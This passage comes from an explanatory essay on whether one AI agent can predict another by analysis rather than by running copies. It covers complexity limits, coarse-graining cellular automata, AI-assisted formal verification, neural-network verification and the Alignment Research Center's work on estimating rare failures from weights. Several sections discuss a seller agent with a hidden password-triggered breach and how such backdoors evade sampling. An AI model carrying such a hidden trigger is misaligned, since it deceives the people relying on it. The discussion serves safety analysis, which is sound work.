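Matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the work of running a neural network, has shortcuts, but there is a limit to how much they can save. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25, from a previous record of about 2.371. A month later it proved that any method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, as Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). For *n* = 1,000, the school method takes a billion multiplications, and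 any arithmetic method needs at least about 2.8 million multiplications or divisions. There is no such proof for methods that work on individual bits, although Gasarch thinks the same limit probably applies to them.

This limit on how quickly the complete table can be computed doesn't apply to a single fact about it. For example, computing just one of its million entries means multiplying one row by one column, which takes 1,000 multiplications.

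### Irreducible systems and their shortcuts

The theorems above are compatible with most agents being easy to predict and only contrived ones being hard. However, Stephen Wolfram suggested, based on numerical experiments, that most systems with complex behaviour are computationally irreducible. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after *t* steps with drastically less work than going through the *t* steps. If Wolfram is right and this holds for agents, running a copy would be the best way to get the full output of a typical agent. But his claim is a conjecture, and for nearly all complex systems nobody has proved irreducibility.

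Wolfram's standard examples are the elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that are either black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Under some rules the row soon stops changing or repeats itself, while under others, such as rule 30, it looks random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row.

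The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), objected that people seldom want to know every cell. They looked for rules with a coarse-graining, a blurred version that one can calculate without the original. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and gave each block a single colour by some scheme, such as black if all its cells are black. A scheme works if one can calculate the coarse colours *N* steps later from the current ones alone by a fixed rule. To test a scheme, one calculates what every possible group of three neighbouring blocks leads to after *N* steps. The scheme fails if two groups with the same coarse colours lead to different coarse colours.

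Rule 146 is simple enough to coarse-grain by hand, although its behaviour looks random and it may be irreducible. Each cell is either black (1) or white (0). A cell becomes 1 if the three cells centred on it are 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. The coarse-graining groups cells into blocks of three and treats a block as black only if it is 111.

Suppose three cells in a row all become 1 in some step. Their new values depend on five old cells, *a b c d e*, so *abc*, *bcd* and *cde* must each be one of the three patterns.

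- If *abc* is 001, then *bcd* begins with 01, and none of the patterns does.
- If *abc* is 100, then *bcd* begins with 00 and has to be 001. That makes *cde* begin with 01, which is again impossible.
- If *abc* is 111, then *bcd* begins with 11 and has to be 111, and so does *cde*.

All five cells must therefore have been 1. By the same reasoning, a run of five 1s requires seven 1s in the step before, and seven require nine. Those nine cells are the block and the neighbouring block on each side. After three steps, then, a block is black exactly when it and both its neighbours were black at the start. This is rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which black regions shrink from the edges until they disappear.

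To find out whether a block will be black after 3,000 steps, one can check whether the 6,003 cells centred on it are all black at the start, instead of running the steps, which takes about nine million updates of single cells. But the answer is nearly always no, because a random row almost never contains 6,003 consecutive black cells. Most of what makes rule 146 look random also happens on a scale too small to show up in the coarse colours.

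Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes of behaviour. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left with right or black with white. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, attributes these failures to limited computing power and argues that almost all cellular automata have coarse-grainings at a large enough scale. With two coarse colours, there are 65,534 schemes to try for blocks of four cells and more than four billion for blocks of five.

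But not all of the 240 rules became predictable, because the coarse version of a rule can be as complicated as the original. With blocks of six cells, their method reduced rule 110 only from 64 block patterns to 63. Rule 110 was also the only one of the 256 that they knew to be irreducible. Its one simple coarse-graining, which Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call trivial, tracks the pattern 01010. The rule never produces that pattern, so after the start the prediction is always that it is absent.

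These results show that an irreducible system can have predictable properties, but not that those properties are ones anybody cares about. Israeli and Goldenfeld could try thousands of schemes and keep whichever worked, whereas the buyer needs a shortcut for a particular question. The buyer may still find one, because agents that pursue goals tend to bring about the same result in many different circumstances. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees whatever the individual air molecules do, so anyone can predict the temperature without following the molecules. If the seller reliably works towards delivering, delivery may be predictable in the same way, even if the exact sequence of its messages is not.

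### Hardness that people only assumed

When computer scientists call a problem hard, they are mostly relying on an assumption. Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field lacked the tools to prove strong limits outright, so it derived them from conjectures such as P ≠ NP. These conjectures bear in particular on the buyer's question of whether any input at all would make the seller break the contract.

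If the inputs are *n* bits long, a buyer who runs copies may need 2^*n* episodes to be sure that no input triggers a breach, or about 10^30 for 100 bits. Determining whether such an input exists is a version of the satisfiability problem (SAT), the problem of determining whether a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables can be made true by any setting of them. A proposed setting is quick to check, just as one episode shows whether a given input triggers a breach. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. If P = NP, and the algorithm that proved it was practical, analysis could find a hidden breach without trying the inputs one by one, and nobody would need to run copies to search for one.

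Whether P = NP is still unknown. Fortnow thinks P ≠ NP, but he points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that the answer might matter little in practice. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers do well on the cases people care about. He also writes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that hard cases have become rare in ordinary work unless you go looking for them.

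The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a stronger assumption. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999 for 3-SAT, in which the formula is a list of conditions on three variables each. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is a fixed number above zero. Under a stronger version, SETH, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2^*n* settings as the conditions get longer. SETH would have supported Cannell's argument, since it suggests that you can do little better than try every input to find the one bad one.

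Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT, and for versions with longer conditions, whose running time is 2 to the power of at most a constant times *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*). This exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for every positive *c*, the algorithm takes less than 2^(*cn*) time once *n* is large enough. A proof-checking program verified a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, and by late November Cook (2026) had reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Any argument for running copies that relies on ETH or SETH therefore no longer works. Its conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow notes of such results in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but it needs a different argument.

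The refutation doesn't give the buyer a usable shortcut. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The algorithm also brings no improvement for some other famous NP problems, according to Computational Complexity, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same would happen with a seller's code. If the seller performs a million operations on a 100-bit input, a standard translation has about a million variables, one for each intermediate result. Even an algorithm that took only 2^1,000 steps on that formula would be far slower than trying all 2^100 inputs.

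The episode does change how much weight such assumptions deserve. In 2016 Fortnow had listed SETH among the assumptions that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published some old notes on why he had believed a similar conjecture, about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. His reasons were that many people had looked for a much faster algorithm and failed, which he called "not mathematical evidence", and his own opinion. A record of human failure is weak evidence about what superintelligences will find. But their discoveries may not all favour analysis. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, this means that the permanent, a function of a table of numbers,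 has no algebraic circuits of moderate size. Later discoveries cannot overturn results like this one or the time hierarchy theorem, because their proofs don't depend on any conjecture.

*Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) is perhaps the best support for Cannell from a complexity theorist. Fortnow writes there that simulation is the only known way to deal with "general polynomial-time algorithms", which are roughly all the reasonably fast ones. But he was explaining why P ≠ NP is so difficult to prove. A proof has to cover all of these algorithms, including any that reach their output in a way no one can understand, whereas the buyer only has to predict one particular seller.

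Running copies isn't necessarily the better method even when the seller was designed to be hard to analyse. Suppose its makers add a secret password that causes it to break the contract, and store only a scrambled form of the password in the code. If current beliefs about cryptography are right, the buyer couldn't feasibly work out the password from the scrambled form. But running copies through a million episodes would almost certainly not reveal it either, while someone reading the code would at least see that there is a locked branch and could refuse to sign. Theory therefore supports Cannell's view about the full output of arbitrary programs, but leaves open whether the buyer can establish a particular property of a particular seller with less computation than running copies would take.

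## Could agents be built so that their behaviour can be proved in advance?

An agent's makers could save the buyer a lot of trouble by writing the agent together with a proof of what it will do. This was rhollerith's main argument in *Dreams of AIXI*. With enough skilled programmers, rhollerith thought, every program could come with such a proof, and nobody would need to test or debug it. Superintelligences would have that skill, so rhollerith expected them to "almost never resort to testing and debugging".

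Cannell answered that formal verification (proving properties of programs) had been astronomically expensive the few times anyone had tried it on large software. He wrote that if rhollerith had a better way, perhaps rhollerith should start a company. rhollerith wouldn't have invested in one, but pointed out that chip designers already relied heavily on formal verification.

### A loop that cannot overspend

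Suppose the buyer pays a deposit of *B* cents for the seller to spend on hardware, and wants to be sure that the seller never spends more than that. All of the seller's payments go through this loop, in which every request *r* is a positive amount:

```
spent = 0
for each request r:
    if spent + r <= B:
        pay r
        spent = spent + r
```

To prove that the seller can't overspend, we need an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that *spent* equals the total paid so far and is at most *B*. It is true at the start, when both amounts are zero. If a request fails the test, nothing changes. If it passes, *spent* and the total paid both rise by *r*, and the test ensures that the new amount is at most *B*. The invariant is therefore true after every request in any sequence, which running the loop on even a billion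 sequences would not establish.

Robert Floyd introduced this kind of reasoning for flowcharts in 1967, and Tony Hoare turned it into a system of rules for programs in 1969. Hoare's rule for loops is a general form of the argument above. Proving that a loop eventually stops takes a separate argument, usually about a quantity that shrinks with each pass and can't shrink forever. Edsger Dijkstra urged programmers to develop the program and the proof together, and said that testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none. rhollerith's confidence came from studying this work.

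### From person-years to weeks

For decades, the effort needed to write proofs supported Cannell's view. The best-known verified program is seL4, the kernel (the innermost part) of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of C, and its complete proof has about 200,000 lines, according to Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The work took about 22 person-years, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), even though the proof doesn't cover complex parts such as memory management, which lie outside the kernel. Adding one feature later took another person-year of re-proving. Three critics of verification, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, had predicted this problem in 1979. They pointed out that real programs keep changing, and they saw no reason why a modified program should be easier to verify than the original.

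AI has drastically reduced the work this takes. Donaldson switched most of his work from formal methods to random testing about ten years ago because proofs didn't scale, and he describes the leading models of late 2025 as a step change. Progress since then has been fast but uneven. In February 2026, *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) tested whether models could write verified versions of 77 classical algorithms. They succeeded 40.3% of the time in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic prover, but only 7.8% of the time in Lean, where the model has to write out the proof. In June, *AxDafny* (2026) still reported a success rate of only 28.0% on a set of hard competition problems.

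*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs for all 1,007 programming problems in a benchmark. The benchmark supplies each program and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. By October, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in Lean, in about 35 hours. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. When the benchmark came out in May, the best model had proved 13.95% of the problems, but it had one attempt at each and used a different proof system, whereas the agents in October could check their work and try again. The team also ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's own rules on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and it failed on only one.

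These programs are short, but two other projects are closer to the scale of seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) used them to verify an engine that translates JavaScript programs into machine code as they run.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Effort |
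|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700, plus 600 of assembly | about 200,000 | about 22 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | about 1.6 million | two researchers directing AI agents for 102 days |
| SafeJIT | about 6,500 | about 485,000 | one researcher directing AI agents for four weeks |

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while Ebner's shows only that the engine never crashes. The newer proofs are so long partly because they cover the machine code instruction by instruction. Length matters much less when no human has to write or read the proof. Ebner wrote about 180 prompts, 68 of which were variations on "please continue". The xv6 project cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers and the researchers' time.

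Updating a proof when the code changes has become faster too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match new versions of the xv6 code. A typical update took an agent 35 minutes, and the longest took about 12 hours.

The earlier price comparison used a made-up cost of $500,000 for an analysis. If the analysis cost $10,000 instead, running copies would be cheaper only for questions that needed fewer than 10,000 one-dollar episodes. Checking a proof also takes far less work than finding one. For example, a 24-core computer checks the whole xv6 development in 81 minutes. A seller could therefore pay for the proof once and let every customer check it, so each buyer may pay less than $10,000.

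### Stating the promise

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows, but not that it is the theorem people wanted. Stating the right theorem is now often the harder part. On the benchmark that Serbanuta and colleagues used, the best model in May wrote correct code from a description 92% of the time, but a correct specification only 48%.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed a mistake of this kind. They had a theorem that was meant to show that xv6's files survive a crash, but it assumed that the machine restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't show this. An AI agent had noted the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished.

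A buyer who gets a proof from a stranger has more reason to worry, since the stranger may have deliberately chosen a misleading theorem. The buyer doesn't have to read the proof, but does have to understand what the theorem states. For xv6, the statement of the main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the 21,212 lines that describe the processor. The kernel has only 6,657 lines. Many of the definitions describe hardware, so other proofs can reuse them, but reading a theorem and its definitions isn't always much easier than reading the program.

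"The seller will keep its bargain" is much harder to state formally than a spending limit. The statement would have to specify whether an hour of computing at half speed counts as delivery, and what the seller owes if a flood shuts the data centre. The buyer also wants something to happen, while the xv6 and SafeJIT theorems only rule things out. A version of xv6 that never printed anything would satisfy its theorem. The xv6 proof also doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another, which is roughly what the buyer would need for the promise "the seller will never pass on my data". Researchers have proved both kinds of property for other systems, so the method can handle them even though these particular proofs don't.

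Advanced agents could also choose bargains that are easy to state. A seller could promise that a certain program will run on certain machines for a certain number of hours, rather than promise a good service, and return the deposit automatically if a meter records fewer hours. Such a bargain would leave out much of what human contracts cover with words like "reasonable", and the buyer would have to predict what it leaves out in some other way.

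### What the proof assumes about the world

The proof of the spending loop assumes that *spent* and *r* can be whole numbers of any size. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647 and anything above it typically wraps around to a negative number. Suppose the budget is 1,000 cents, the seller has spent 100, and a request arrives for 2,147,483,600. The sum wraps around to about minus 2.1 billion, which is less than 1,000, so the loop pays. The proof contained no error, but it described a loop on an idealised machine. An attempt to prove the same thing about the real machine code would have failed at this addition and exposed the problem.

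However, a proof always relies on assumptions about a further layer. Ebner's proof covered the machine code but missed two bugs, because its model of the computer left out the conditions that would have exposed them. Some processors keep recently used instructions in a cache, and a program that writes new code must clear the cache before running it. SafeJIT requested this but didn't check whether the request had succeeded, and the model had no such cache. The model also assumed that the operating system would never use very high memory addresses, which SafeJIT would have truncated. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both within minutes. After Ebner corrected the model of the computer, the proofs failed at the code that needed fixing.

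To check their own model, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and compared the results with what the model allowed. They found 35 discrepancies. Many did not affect xv6, but one was that a disk may complete requests in a different order than it received them. They had to change the model and part of the proof.

A seller depends on far more than a disk. A proof can establish that the seller will order replacement machines when some fail, but not that the supplier will have any. Running a copy has the same weakness, since the buyer must make up the supplier's reply. But a proof can cover every possible reply at once, as long as the seller can keep its promise in every case.

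### Networks that nobody wrote

So far the proofs have been about code that a human or AI programmer wrote for a purpose. The programmer had reasons to expect the code to work, which can be written out as a proof. Donaldson suspects that language models are good at proofs because writing one is more like programming than like a hard search problem. The weights of a trained network come with no such reasons, and tools that verify networks have to search.

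In a common type of network, each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A verifier starts with a range of possible inputs and works out the range of each neuron in turn. Suppose the input *x* is between −1 and 1, two identical neurons each output *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network outputs the difference between them. Each neuron's range is 0 to 1, so from the ranges alone the difference could be anything from −1 to 1, though it is always 0. The verifier can show this by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x* is negative, both neurons output 0, and if it is positive, both output *x*, so the difference is 0 either way. But every neuron that needs a split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 cases, so a good verifier must find ways to skip nearly all of them.

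Research groups compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the latest round, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the verification of networks an open problem. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ by at most a small amount from those of a given photo. The verifiers run on a single machine with at most one graphics processor, and have up to six hours for each set of tasks. One set uses ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights each. Another uses VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Verifiers can generally cover only a smaller set of inputs when the network is larger.

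A network with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times as large as VGG16. Stating the property to be proved is an even bigger problem than the network's size. A small change to each pixel is easy to write down as a range of numbers, but nobody knows how to do the same for "every conversation in which a rival makes a tempting offer". Donaldson also doubts that AI will fundamentally change what automatic search can do, because a clever model doesn't reduce the number of cases. A superintelligence might instead discover why a network behaves as it does and base a proof on that. Estimating behaviour from the weights is easier than proving it and may become possible sooner.

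### Why the provers still run tests

The agents that wrote these proofs ran programs constantly. Before accepting the Lean translations of the benchmark programs, Serbanuta and colleagues ran them on 19,555 test cases. Ebner calls tests "invaluable" because a failing test could locate in minutes a bug that would have taken hours to find from a stuck proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote verified security software, and the cost of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. The prover still missed some defects, which were found only through tests, trials with other people's software and human review.

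This is weak evidence about superintelligences. Today's models learned programming from people who routinely test their code, and may have picked up the habit. Testing also takes less effort than proof because proofs are slow to find, and that advantage could shrink. But even a superintelligence couldn't prove that a description of a disk matches the actual disk, because checking that requires using the disk. rhollerith's "almost never" is therefore too strong for programs that depend on the physical world.

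Cannell could still be wrong about the number of copies. Finding a one-in-a-million breach by running copies takes about three million episodes. If a proof rules out the breach, the remaining runs only have to check the proof's assumptions, and many of those runs would test disks and networks instead of agents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 77 test programs to check their model, and Ebner's main robustness test used 204 hostile inputs.

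### Would an agent rebuild itself to be trusted?

If customers turn away sellers they can't verify, a seller has a good reason to become verifiable. How much it would lose by doing so depends on what kind of program it is, and for ordinary code the loss may be small. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified an operating system that hadn't been designed for proof, and apart from fixing bugs they changed very little. Ebner, by contrast, changed SafeJIT to make the proof easier, for instance by having the compiler handle each part of the code generator separately. On four small benchmarks, Google's JavaScript engine was up to about 2.9 times as fast as SafeJIT by a rough estimate, but it was slower on one of them. SafeJIT also lacks much of JavaScript and leaves out the most aggressive optimisations, which would be much harder to verify and are where most bugs in commercial on-the-fly compilers occur.

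Nobody appears to have measured how much ability a capable AI agent would lose if it were rebuilt so that its behaviour could be proved in advance. Researchers can train image classifiers to be easier to verify, usually with some loss of accuracy. For an agent that negotiates and plans, the loss could be anything from slight to nearly total, since no one has written a conventional program with comparable abilities.

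An easier option for the seller is to keep its network and put a small proved program around it. The spending loop is such a program. Its proof doesn't depend on where the requests come from, so they could come from a network with a trillion weights that nobody understands. The proof also still holds after any retraining of the network, whereas a copy made before the retraining would be out of date. xv6 has a small working example, a sandbox in which a user can run any unverified program. Its theorem guarantees that the program can't corrupt the kernel or open new files for writing. But the program can still print anything on the screen, including a fake prompt.

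Similarly, a seller inside the spending loop can't exceed its budget but could spend all of it on useless hardware. To guarantee delivery, the proved program would have to be able to deliver without the network. For example, it could reserve some machines and hand them to the buyer if the network had not arranged anything better by the deadline. The seller would then have to leave those machines idle or rent them out only for short periods, so it would give up some profit in order to be trusted.

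Agents will go to that trouble only for promises that they want others to believe. A seller may gladly prove that it can't overspend a deposit, but it won't want to prove its lowest price, and a chess player gains nothing by proving its next move to an opponent. An agent won't supply a proof of something it would rather hide, so a simulator that has its code must analyse the code unaided, run a copy or rely on a behavioural model.

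## Can a trained network be analysed for less than it costs to run it?

A buyer who can't get a proof that the seller will never break its contract may still be satisfied with an estimate that it does so about once in a million dealings. Estimating a rate that low by running copies takes millions of episodes. If the buyer could deduce the rate from the seller's weights with less computation, it would have much less reason to run copies, even of networks that nobody designed to be understood.

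The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to check whether powerful AI systems are safe, is trying to make such deductions possible. Its 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds for one input in a million, and somebody who understands the network can see that they are independent. The chance of all three is then 10^−6 · 10^−6 · 10^−6 = 10^−18. Estimating this by running the network until the catastrophe happens would take about 10^18 runs, whereas estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results would take about three million.

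The shortcut still requires running episodes, though a better understanding of the three conditions might further reduce the number needed. It also works only if the conditions are independent. If a single hidden factor can cause all three, the true chance could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

The center's main conjecture is that deduction can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, there should be an estimator *G* that works as follows. Each network of that type, with weights *θ*, has an explanation *π* of its structure, which is at most about as long as the list of its weights. Given the weights, the explanation and a tolerance ε, the estimator takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, and its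 result satisfies

(*G*(*θ*, *π*, ε) − E[*M*(*x*)])² ≤ ε² · Var[*M*(*x*)].

Here *M*(*x*) is the network's output on input *x*, and E and Var are the mean and variance over random inputs. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random runs. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 runs and an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

An explanation could succeed trivially by stating the average. The full version of the principle therefore requires *G* to answer many different, randomly chosen questions about the network from the same explanation.

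The estimator also has to be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure. The center has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. This is meant to prevent mistakes about networks that behave well only on the inputs a tester happens to try. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs of *n* bits each. Sampling would put its average at 1. A mechanistic estimator whose explanation suggests an average of 0 would correct only for the hundred inputs it has seen, giving an estimate of 100/2^*n*, which is practically zero for long inputs. That estimate would be far too low if the network always outputs 1, but the center believes there would then be a short reason why it does, which a good explanation would contain.

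It isn't obvious that deduction can keep up with sampling, since random samples are representative whether or not anyone understands the network. The argument that it can is that if an average differs from what a simple calculation predicts by more than chance allows, something in the network must be causing the difference. Take a circuit that outputs 1 only if bits *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and bits *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Treating the two pairs as independent gives a chance of 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16. The true chance is 1/8, because only three bits need to be 1. An explanation that includes the shared bit *x*₂ corrects the estimate without running the circuit.

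Sometimes there is no such reason. Suppose a circuit's output depends on only ten of its hundred input bits and happens, by chance, to be 1 in 49% of the 1,024 possible cases. The explanation can identify which ten bits matter, but the estimator then has to go through the cases. If it only has time for 512 of them, it will do at most slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling, which by itself would save the buyer no computation. The center expects to save computation on trained networks because they should have a lot of structure to exploit.

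The principle also applies only to averages, so it gives no faster way to predict what a deterministic seller will do in one known situation than running a single episode.

### Passing statistics through the layers

The best evidence that deduction can beat sampling comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of layered network. Most of the tests used the ReLU activation function, which turns a negative weighted sum into zero, as in the networks that verifiers check. The networks were untrained, with random weights. The task was to estimate the average output when every input is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

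Their method, cumulant propagation, calculates statistics called cumulants without sending any inputs through the network. It calculates them for the inputs, then for each layer's activity in turn, up to the output. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order ones measure how lopsided the activity is. For a bell curve, all cumulants of third order and above are zero.

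Suppose a neuron in the first layer has two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and weights them by 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. After ReLU, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by sampling, with a standard error of 1%, would take about 21,000 runs.

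The covariances matter from the second layer on. The network in the earlier example outputs the difference between two identical neurons, which is always zero. With bell-curve inputs, each neuron's output has a variance of 0.341. Treating the neurons as independent would give the difference a variance of 0.682, wrongly implying that it is often well above zero. With the covariance included, which is also 0.341, the variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 · 0.341 = 0.

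Errors arise because activity no longer follows a bell curve after a ReLU. Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives only the output of one neuron in the first. If we treat that output as a bell curve with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, about a quarter of the curve lies below zero. The second ReLU would set those negative values to zero, so we would predict an average of 0.485 after it. The real output is never negative, so the second ReLU leaves the true average at 0.399.

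Width largely solves this problem. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs, and the distribution of such a sum is usually close to a bell curve. The third and higher cumulants describe how it still differs from one. Tracking them takes a lot of computation, because for a layer of 256 neurons the table of covariances has about 65,000 entries, while the table of third-order cumulants has nearly 17 million. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the larger tables in a compressed form, which reduces the computation by a factor roughly equal to the layer's width without changing the result.

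For a network of width *n*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², which is faster by a factor of *n*, apart from constants. The simplest useful version tracks only means and covariances. It takes about as much arithmetic as *n* runs of the network, but its squared error shrinks like 1/*n*², which sampling would need *n*² runs to achieve. The theorem holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU. It also requires a target squared error of about 1/*n*² or less.

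The tests used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, and took the true averages from about 17 billion runs of each network. With four hidden layers at the full width, the best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons measure computing by the number of arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often took longer to run than sampling, because the team had made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

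The most relevant result for the buyer concerns rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each neuron output 1 if its activity exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, and estimated how often a neuron would output 1. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs, their method was off by less than 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling would need about six million runs for the same accuracy, roughly a thousand times as many, and 5,695 runs would normally produce no such event.

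The method can do this because it can use the mean, spread and lopsidedness of a neuron's activity (its low-order cumulants) to calculate how much of the distribution lies beyond any threshold. This assumes that extreme activity in the network follows from the shape of its ordinary activity. The assumption is reasonable for random weights, but not for a seller that breaks its contract only on receiving a password. The breach is not an extreme version of anything the seller ordinarily does, and the low-order cumulants would barely reflect it.

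### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

Training is likely to make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the low-order ones will miss them. The center compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, but nobody has found one that works in general.

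The Alignment Research Center's attempts to analyse small trained networks show that much work remains. *AlgZoo* presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The main examples have to find the position of the second-largest number in a short list. The center counts a network as explained only if its researchers can deduce the network's accuracy from its weights.

Researchers have estimated a small network's error rate from its weights. The network has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input. Its possible inputs form a plane, which divides into wedges. Within each wedge, the network multiplies each number by a fixed weight and compares the results. In all but two wedges, the weights guarantee the right answer. In those two, the weights differ by only about one part in 2,048, so the network makes a mistake only when the numbers are nearly equal. That happens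 for about one input in 13,000, which is close to the measured error rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

A network with 32 parameters, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, was harder to analyse. The number of regions to check grows exponentially with depth, so the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce that number. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network.

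The researchers did not succeed with a third network, which has 432 parameters and 16 neurons. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. Two of these, for example, together keep track of the largest number so far. The researchers used what they had learned to build a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and they could not produce a good estimate of its accuracy from what they knew. The post presents matching sampling on this network as an open challenge.

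Sampling is hard to beat here because the network takes so little computation to run. One run needs about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs need about three million, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. Those runs estimate the network's accuracy with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. An analyst has to get a smaller error with the same three million multiplications, even after researchers have spent far more effort finding the explanation.

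A network with a trillion weights isn't necessarily a billion times harder to analyse than one with a thousand, because a layer of only 16 neurons lacks the averaging that makes wide layers predictable. Wu and colleagues list narrow networks as an open problem even when the weights are random. But there is no successful example at any larger size. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an individual researcher's account of the center's work, says the center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, also from the center, describes analysing trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

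### A contest between analysis and sampling

The 2026 contest that this post announced was again about random networks. The center ran it with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Prizes totalled more than $150,000. Contestants submitted programs that took a network's weights and predicted the average activity of each neuron in the last layer. They could use any method, including sampling. The score was the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, counting any share below a tenth as a tenth, and lower scores were better.

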